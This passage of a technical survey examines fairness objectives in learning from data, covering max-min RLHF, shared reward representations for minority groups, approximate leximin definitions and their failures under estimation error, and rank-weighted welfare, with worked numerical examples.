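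The smaller sample size of adaptive sampling depends on two practical conditions. First, the learner must be able to return to the parties repeatedly, although *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (2025) gives a method with near-optimal sample size that needs only about √M rounds of sampling, or around ten for 100 parties. Second, the learner must be allowed to randomize. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues proved that finding a single predictor in the original set, without mixing, can require dM/ε² observations even with adaptive sampling, which in the example is 10 million instead of 110,000. A learner optimizing the average can use a single predictor and still need only the smaller sample.

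### Max-min training of language models

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) applied the egalitarian objective to language models. They first proved a lower bound on the distance between a group's true reward and a single reward model fitted to everyone's choices. The bound is proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the population, so it is largest for small groups with distinctive tastes.

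Their method fits a separate reward model for each group. If the developers don't know who belongs to which group, the algorithm assigns each person to the reward model that makes that person's recorded choices most probable, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. Then, at each step of training the language model, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to raise that group's reward, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. Each update therefore depends on the estimated reward of only one group.

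In the larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated annotators with opposing preferences, and the language model was Tulu2-7B, which has seven billion parameters. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices correctly 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times the size of the second, accuracy for the second group fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

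Chakraborty and colleagues then compared the trained models with the original one on three pairs of groups. Averaged over the pairs, max-min training won 56.6% of comparisons judged by the first group's preferences and 57.2% of those judged by the second's. Training on a single reward model won 55.0% and 45.4%, respectively, when the first group was ten times larger, and 55.2% and 52.9% when the groups were equal. The equal split seems the fairer comparison, because the setup describes evenly divided users for the max-min method. On that comparison, max-min training's advantage for the second group is about four points, measured on only 50 prompts. These results suggest that separate reward models keep a larger group's preferences from overriding a smaller group's, but the experiments didn't include max-min training when the worst-off group has little data.

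### When the worst-off group is a minority

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2026) addresses that case. A group's reward model has an error of order √(d/N_u), where d is here the number of weights in the model and N_u is the number of comparisons from that group. Suppose a minority provides 100 of a data set's 10,000 comparisons. Its reward model then has an error about ten times as large as that of the majority, which provides the other 9,900. If the minority is also the worst-off group, max-min training optimizes this poorly estimated reward and makes no use of the majority's comparisons. An average weighted by population gives the minority's error a weight of only 1%.

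Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the small experiment from *MaxMin-RLHF*, in which a majority prefers positive film reviews and a minority prefers short ones. The minority's score fell as its share of the data shrank, and it came close to the majority's only when that share reached about 20%.

Their remedy is a form of the joint estimation that Zhong and colleagues used. It treats each group's weights as a mixture of K lists of weights shared by all groups. With K = 2, the minority's own data have to determine only one number, the proportion in which the two lists are mixed, instead of all d weights.

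The main lemma of *SharedRep-RLHF* states that every group's error shrinks with the total number of comparisons, N, whatever the size of the group. That can't be true for very small groups. If a minority has made one comparison and the majority has made a million, the shared lists may be known accurately, but the minority's mixing proportion is still almost entirely unknown. The proof in the 2025 version treats the estimation error as if it were the same for every group. The bound by Zhong and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because it includes a term that shrinks only with each party's own comparisons. *SharedRep-RLHF* also includes a theorem that shared estimation beats separate estimation. The theorem assumes that every reward function in the model class separates some prompt's responses by a positive margin, but the class includes a reward function that is zero everywhere.

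Mukherjee and colleagues also bound the number of comparisons that max-min training needs by the larger of two terms. The first grows as 1/ε², as in RLHF with a single reward model. The second, which they attribute to the max-min objective, grows as 1/Δ⁴ up to logarithmic factors, where Δ measures how clearly the worst-off group stands out from the others. Halving Δ multiplies the second term by at least 16.

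This is only an upper bound, and there are good reasons to doubt that the second quantity really makes the problem harder. It comes from requiring the planner to identify the worst-off group correctly. When two groups are nearly tied for worst-off, confusing them barely changes the minimum, so accurate estimates of every group's reward are enough. The egalitarian bound by Zhong and colleagues does not include this term.

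The measure Δ is also questionable. It compares the groups' ideal policies, the ones that would suit each group best after the penalty for drifting. It relies on a lemma that the group with the most spread-out ideal policy is the worst off. Suppose group 1 values two responses at 1 and 0, and group 2 values them at 1.1 and 0.6. Both sets of rewards fit the paper's linear model. Group 2 has the weaker preference, so its ideal policy is more spread out, but group 1 gets less reward under every policy. The lemma fails because adding a constant to a group's rewards can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal policy.

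The experiments provide better support for sharing than the theorems do. One uses film reviews, with a majority that prefers short reviews and a minority that cares 70% about positive sentiment and 30% about brevity. Another uses GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a majority that mostly wants short answers and a minority that mostly wants explanations built around guiding questions. Both groups in the mathematics task give correctness a weight of 20%. The table shows the minority's average score:

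| Minority's share of data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared model | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| True rewards known | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

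On film reviews, sharing helped at every minority fraction tested, and most when the minority supplied only 1% of the data. On mathematics, it helped when the minority supplied up to 10%, but separate models did better at 15% and 20%. This is probably because the shared lists can't represent the minority's tastes exactly. That limitation matters less than estimation error when the minority has few comparisons, but more when it has enough data for its own model.

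The mathematics scores for separate models don't rise steadily with the minority's share. They fall from 0.24 at a 1% share to 0.14 at 5%, a drop much larger than the reported margins of error, which are at most 0.004. Those margins may leave out differences between training runs, so the exact size of the shared model's advantage at 5% is uncertain. In that setting, the shared model's answers beat those of a model trained on the true rewards 25% of the time, compared with 5% for separate models.

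Neither experiment trains a model to maximize the average of the separately estimated rewards, so the scores don't measure how much more data is needed to maximize the minimum instead. But they do show a substantial loss from estimating the minority's reward poorly. Developers who can still collect data can also ask the minority more questions, in line with Cousins's sampling rule. In the example with 10,000 comparisons, 900 more from the minority would add 9% to the data set and cut the error of the minority's separate reward model by a factor of about three. Doubling the data set in the original proportions would cut that error by a factor of only 1.4.

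## Leximin beyond the worst-off party

With enough data, max-min training brings the worst-off party's reward close to its best possible value, but it doesn't ensure the same accuracy for the second-worst-off party and those above it, whose rewards full leximin also compares. A bound on the minimum, such as the one Zhong and colleagues label "Leximin", therefore gives little information about the full ordering.

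### The jump at a tie

Suppose policy A gives two parties rewards of (0.500, 0.510) and policy B gives them (0.499, 0.950). Leximin ranks A first, but a small error reverses the choice, as in the first section's leximin example. If the planner overestimates the first party's reward under B by slightly more than 0.001, it chooses B, which lowers the minimum by only 0.001 but raises the second party's reward by 0.440.

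That mistake happens to help the second party far more than it hurts the first, but a similar mistake can hurt one party without helping the other. Suppose policy C gives rewards of (0.500, 0.950), so that it ties with A on the lowest reward and has a higher second-lowest reward. If the planner overestimates the first party's reward under A by any amount, they choose A, and the second party loses 0.440.

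No continuous welfare function can represent this ordering. Leximin ranks the policy that gives the two parties (0.500 − t, 0.950) below A for every t > 0, but it ranks C, the policy at t = 0, above A. A continuous function that matched the rankings for t > 0 could not give C a higher value than A.

The jump makes the right policy hard to identify from data. If observations have a standard deviation of 0.5, a planner who wants to pick A over B 95% of the time needs about 1.35 million observations of the first party under each policy. More data doesn't help the plug-in planner choose between A and C, because their lowest rewards are exactly equal. In large samples, chance decides which estimate is higher, so the planner picks the wrong policy about half the time. The second party's average loss stays near 0.22.

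A cleverer method can't identify the leximin-best policy in every problem either. For any sample size, there is a positive t so small that the data look almost the same whether A's rival gives the two parties (0.500, 0.950) or (0.500 − t, 0.950). The leximin-best policy is the rival in the first case and A in the second, so a method that is usually right in one case is usually wrong in the other. But always picking the rival leaves the worst-off party at most t worse off. Leximin is a more reasonable learning target if the planner may ignore such tiny losses, but specifying precisely which losses to ignore is surprisingly hard.

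### An approximate definition for learning

In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana and colleagues study this problem for predictors that serve several demographic groups. They minimize the highest group error, then the second-highest, and so on, which is leximin if a group's reward is 1 minus its error. They believe they are the first to study lexicographic fairness when the planner must estimate the quantities involved.

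The obvious approximate definition requires every sorted reward to be within α of the corresponding reward under the exact leximin solution. Diana and colleagues reject it because of an example with three groups and two classifiers. The planner may randomize between the classifiers. With α = 0.005, the rewards are:

| Choice | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
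| Second classifier | 0.490 | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Equal mixture | 0.495 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

The exact solution is the first classifier, because any use of the second classifier lowers group 1's reward. Suppose the planner overestimates group 1's reward under the second classifier by 0.010. All mixtures then appear to tie at a lowest reward of 0.500, and the equal mixture has the highest second-lowest reward. The planner therefore chooses the equal mixture, which lowers the lowest reward by only 0.005. But the highest reward falls from 1.000 to 0.750, so the mixture fails the obvious definition by a wide margin.

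A small error changed the probabilities only slightly in the earlier Nash example with mixing, but under leximin it raises the probability of using the second classifier from 0 to 1/2.

Diana and colleagues adopt a definition that goes through the positions in order. At each position, it keeps the remaining policies whose reward there is within some slack of the best. The slack can differ between positions and between policies, but it can't exceed α. A policy counts as approximately fair if, for some choice of slacks, its reward at every position is within its own slack plus α of the best remaining policy's. In the example, the first classifier qualifies with no slack. The equal mixture qualifies with a slack of 0.005 at the first position, because the best second-lowest reward among the remaining policies is then 0.750.

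### Computing a solution and bounding the error

A separate lower limit on the second-lowest reward complicates optimization because mixing two policies that meet the limit can produce one that doesn't. For example, if one classifier gives two groups rewards of (0.5, 1) and another gives them (1, 0.5), both have a second-lowest reward of 1, but an equal mixture has only 0.75. The sum of the j lowest rewards avoids this problem because a mixture's sum is at least the weighted average of the two original sums. Once the j − 1 lowest rewards are at their best values, maximizing this sum is the same as maximizing the j-th lowest reward.

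Diana and colleagues therefore place lower limits on the total reward of sets of groups. The algorithm finds the set furthest below its limit by sorting the groups by reward, so it doesn't have to check every set, of which there can be over a million with 20 groups. It solves for each position in turn by playing a game like the one Haghtalab and colleagues use, with an opponent who penalizes the worst violation of the limits.

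The number of rounds the proof requires grows as 1/α⁴. For three groups of 1,000 people each and α = 0.1, the formula gives about 7 × 10¹¹ rounds for the third position alone. The result shows that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, given a fast method for ordinary classification, but not that it is fast in practice.

The data requirement looks much better. Let β be the largest error in any group's estimated reward under any predictor. If a predictor satisfies the definition on the sample with tolerance α, Diana and colleagues prove that it satisfies the definition on the true distribution with tolerance α + 2β. For classifiers with VC dimension d and a total sample of n, it is enough for each group to have about

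(d log n + log M) / α²

observations, leaving out constants and the confidence level. This is the ordinary rate, and the number of groups M enters the requirement for each group only through a logarithm. The total still grows roughly in proportion to M, because every group needs its own observations.

For the version based on sums, which Diana and colleagues' algorithm satisfies, the tolerance becomes α + 2ℓβ, where ℓ is the number of positions the planner cares about. Each group then needs ℓ² times as many observations, or 25 times as many for five positions, because the sum of ℓ rewards must meet the same tolerance as a single reward. The factor disappears if the planner allows a tolerance of ℓα for the sums. The two versions agree when α is zero, but the researchers don't know precisely how the two relate when α is positive.

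### How little the definition can guarantee

An ordinary rate for a discontinuous ordering should raise suspicion. The explanation is that the slacks may be negative, which the proof relies on when it adds each predictor's estimation error to its slack.

In the earlier example with policies A and C, the planner might overestimate A's lowest reward by 0.001 and choose A. If C and every mixture of the two policies are given a slack of −0.001 at the first position, each has to beat the best lowest reward by 0.001 to stay in the comparison. None can, so only A remains. A then passes the second position because no other policy is left to compare it with. It therefore counts as approximately fair for the true rewards, even though C is just as good for the first party and better by 0.440 for the second.

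The same construction works for any policy whose lowest reward is within α of the best, so the definition, taken literally, adds nothing to a guarantee on the minimum. Requiring nonnegative slacks would fix the definition by keeping C from dropping out, but the theorem would then be false in this example.

A planner can get a guarantee for the second position by applying the same deliberate tolerance to every policy. Suppose every reward estimate is within β of the truth. The planner keeps all policies whose estimated lowest reward is within 2β of the highest such estimate, then picks the one with the highest estimated second-lowest reward. The leximin-best policy is always kept, because estimation errors can put its lowest reward at most 2β behind the highest estimate. The chosen policy's second-lowest reward is then at most 2β below the leximin-best policy's, and its lowest reward is at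 most 4β below the best possible. With β = 0.001, the planner would keep both A and C and correctly choose C.

This guarantee has the ordinary rate, but it does not extend past the second position. In the example with three groups, if the gap between the classifiers for group 1 is as small as β, the same rule can lead the planner to choose the equal mixture. That choice raises the second-lowest reward from 0.500 to 0.750 and lowers the highest by 0.250, however small β is.

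### Errors in the optimizer

A planner who knows every reward exactly may still have an optimizer that finds only approximately optimal policies. Hartman and colleagues study this case in *Leximin Approximation*. A common leximin algorithm raises all rewards together and then locks those that can't rise further. Suppose two parties divide one unit and the optimizer returns 0.49 each instead of 0.50. Either party's reward can still rise to 0.51 while the other's stays at 0.49, so the algorithm locks neither and may never stop.

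Hartman and colleagues first rule out two definitions of an approximate solution. Suppose the exact solution gives rewards of (1, 2, 3), another policy gives (0.9, 1000, 1000), and the permitted error is 10%. The first definition accepts any policy that gives at least 90% of each reward in the exact solution, so it accepts (0.9, 1.8, 2.7) even though (0.9, 1000, 1000) is available. The second definition lets the lowest reward drop to 0.9 and requires 90% of the best second-lowest reward then available. The second-lowest reward must therefore be at least 900, which rejects the exact solution because its second-lowest reward is 2.

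Their own definition compares whole policies. One policy is substantially better than another if, for some k, it is at least as good at each of the first k − 1 positions and better by more than ε at position k. A policy is approximately optimal if no other policy is substantially better. With ε = 0.001, A and B qualify when they are the only options, because neither is substantially better than the other. A doesn't qualify when C is available.

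Hartman and colleagues prove that an additive error of ε in each optimization step gives a final solution with the same ε, regardless of the number of parties. Proportional errors grow slightly, so if the optimizer always achieves at least 90% of the best value, the final guarantee is about 89%. The algorithm uses sums of the lowest rewards, much like the algorithm for classifiers, and always stops.

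These results don't extend to errors in the rewards. An inexact optimizer still uses the true rewards to check whether a policy meets the limits from earlier steps, but a planner with estimated rewards may get the limits themselves wrong. If the estimate of A's lowest reward is 0.001 too high, even a perfect optimizer returns A instead of C, and A is approximately optimal for the true rewards only if ε is at least 0.440. *Leximin Approximation* cites a 2022 paper by Henzinger and colleagues as work motivated by noise, and generalizes one of that paper's definitions.

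### When the planner can recover the exact ordering

Exact recovery is possible when near-ties don't occur. Suppose that whenever two policies have different rewards at the same position in the sorted lists, the difference is at least δ (here a reward gap, not a failure probability). The planner can then estimate every reward to within less than δ/4 and treat any difference below δ/2 as a tie.

This works because sorting doesn't increase the largest error, a fact that Diana and colleagues also use. If every reward estimate is off by less than δ/4, so is every entry in the sorted list, and the estimated difference between two policies at any position is off by less than δ/2. Equal rewards therefore appear less than δ/2 apart, and rewards that differ by at least δ appear more than δ/2 apart. The planner can use δ/2 as the threshold to classify every comparison correctly and recover the entire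 leximin order, including ties.

By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of observations needed for each party under each policy is

8 ln(2K / q) / δ²

where K is the number of parties times the number of policies, and q is the permitted probability of failure. With two parties, ten policies, q = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 21,400. Increasing the number of parties to 100 raises it only to about 33,900. Reducing δ to 0.001, with two parties, raises it to more than 53 million. The dependence on 1/δ² is unavoidable when rewards vary as much as fair coin tosses, since the planner has to tell a tie from a gap of δ.

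The formula resembles the ordinary rate, but δ is the gap between rewards rather than a permitted error. A planner can choose to tolerate a welfare loss of 0.05 but can't choose the size of the gap. The data may not reveal it either, because an exact tie and a very small difference look alike. The planner therefore needs another reason to assume a gap, such as knowing that rewards can only be multiples of 0.05.

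Randomizing between policies removes the gap. If two policies give some party different rewards, their mixtures give it every reward in between, and the sorted rewards usually vary continuously too. The recovery result is therefore mainly useful for choosing from a fixed list of policies.

Without a gap, treating small differences as ties can produce a cycle. Suppose policies X, Y and Z give two parties rewards of (0.54, 0.55), (0.52, 0.70) and (0.50, 0.90), and the planner ignores differences below 0.025. Y beats X because their lowest rewards count as tied and Y's second reward is higher. Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z, because their lowest rewards differ by 0.04. The planner can avoid the cycle by comparing each policy's lowest reward with the largest of the three, 0.54. The planner then keeps X and Y, and chooses Y for its higher second reward.

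### Rank-weighted welfare

A planner who wants to give priority to the worse-off without these jumps can weight rewards by rank. Let R₍₁₎ be the lowest reward, R₍₂₎ the second-lowest, and so on. Rank-weighted welfare is

G(π) = v₁R₍₁₎(π) + v₂R₍₂₎(π) + … + v_M R₍M₎(π)

with weights that add up to 1 and never increase with rank. Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the first rank gives the minimum.

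Sorting doesn't enlarge errors, so an error of at most d in every reward changes G by at most d. G is therefore Lipschitz with λ = 1 for every choice of weights, even when some party's reward is zero, and the plug-in policy loses at most 2d. But like the minimum, G requires the parties' rewards to share a zero and scale, which comparison data don't provide.

Economists have studied a version of this objective for choosing who should receive a treatment, such as job training. The parties are the individuals in a large population. If F(y) is the share of people whose outcome is at most y, welfare is

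∫ Λ(F(y)) dy

taken over all y from zero up, where Λ falls from 1 to 0 as its argument rises from 0 to 1. The weight on a person at rank t, measured as the share of people who are worse off, is the steepness of Λ at t. If Λ is strictly convex, the weight falls with rank, and moving some outcome from a better-off to a worse-off person raises welfare as long as their ranks stay the same.

*Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) describes one family of these functions:

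Λ(t) = (1 − t)^(k−1)

When k = 2, welfare equals the mean outcome. When k = 3, it equals the mean multiplied by 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality (*Evaluating the Impact of Regulatory Policies on Social Welfare in Difference-in-Difference Settings*, 2023). If half the population has an outcome of 1 and half has 0.5, the mean is 0.75 and the Gini coefficient is 1/6, so welfare with k = 3 is 0.625.

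Kitagawa and Tetenov (2021) analysed how well a planner can maximize such a function using data from an experiment. The planner reweights the observed outcomes to estimate the distribution F that each treatment rule would produce, computes welfare from the estimate, and picks the best rule. According to Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of statistical methods for policy choice, the worst-case expected loss is of order

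√(v / n)

where n is the sample size and v is the VC dimension of the set of treatment rules. This is the same rate as for average welfare, and no method can improve on it in the worst case. It requires that everyone had some chance of each treatment and that treatment was as good as random among people with the same observed characteristics. Outcomes also can't have too many extreme values.

Another condition is that Λ has a finite slope at zero, which limits the weight on the people at the very bottom. Because Λ is convex, it is steepest there, so the error in welfare is at most the size of that slope times the area between the estimated and true distribution functions. For the family above, the slope has size k − 1. Raising k from 3 to 101 increases the weight on the lowest ranks from 2 to 100 times the average, which makes the bound on the error 50 times as large. The rate is the same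 for any fixed k, but the constant grows without bound as the objective approaches the minimum.

The result also uses a different measure of inequality from the rest of the comparison between welfare functions, which is based on expected rewards. Here the planner ranks people by the outcomes they actually receive, so a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of 0 or 1 counts as unequal, even though each person's expected reward is 0.5.

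A related objective is the average welfare of the worst-off fraction of the population. It is easier to explain, but it ignores everyone above the cutoff. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* points out that it also does not increase with a transfer between two people below the cutoff.

A planner who uses rank weights gives up the strict priority that defines leximin. With two parties and weights of 2/3 on the worse-off and 1/3 on the other, policy A scores 0.503 and policy B scores 0.649, so the planner chooses B and accepts a loss of 0.001 for the worst-off party in exchange for a gain of 0.440 for the other. Many people would consider this an improvement. To rank A above B, the first weight would have to be more than 440 times the second. A's lead would still be less than 0.001, so the two policies would be as hard to tell apart as before.

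Rank weights can reproduce leximin exactly if different rewards are always at least δ apart, an idea that *Leximin Approximation* credits to Yager. The weights must fall steeply, because a gain of δ at one rank must outweigh losses of up to 1 at every higher rank. With δ = 0.01, making each weight 1/101 of the one before is enough. For five parties, the last weight is then about 10⁻⁸ of the first, and a gain of 0.01 at the fifth rank raises welfare by about 10⁻¹⁰. An error of 0.001 in the lowest reward has an effect ten million times as large. A planner who maximized this function with estimated rewards would therefore often decide near-ties at the lowest rank by chance, as with leximin itself. Treating small differences as ties requires estimates accurate only to within 0.0025.
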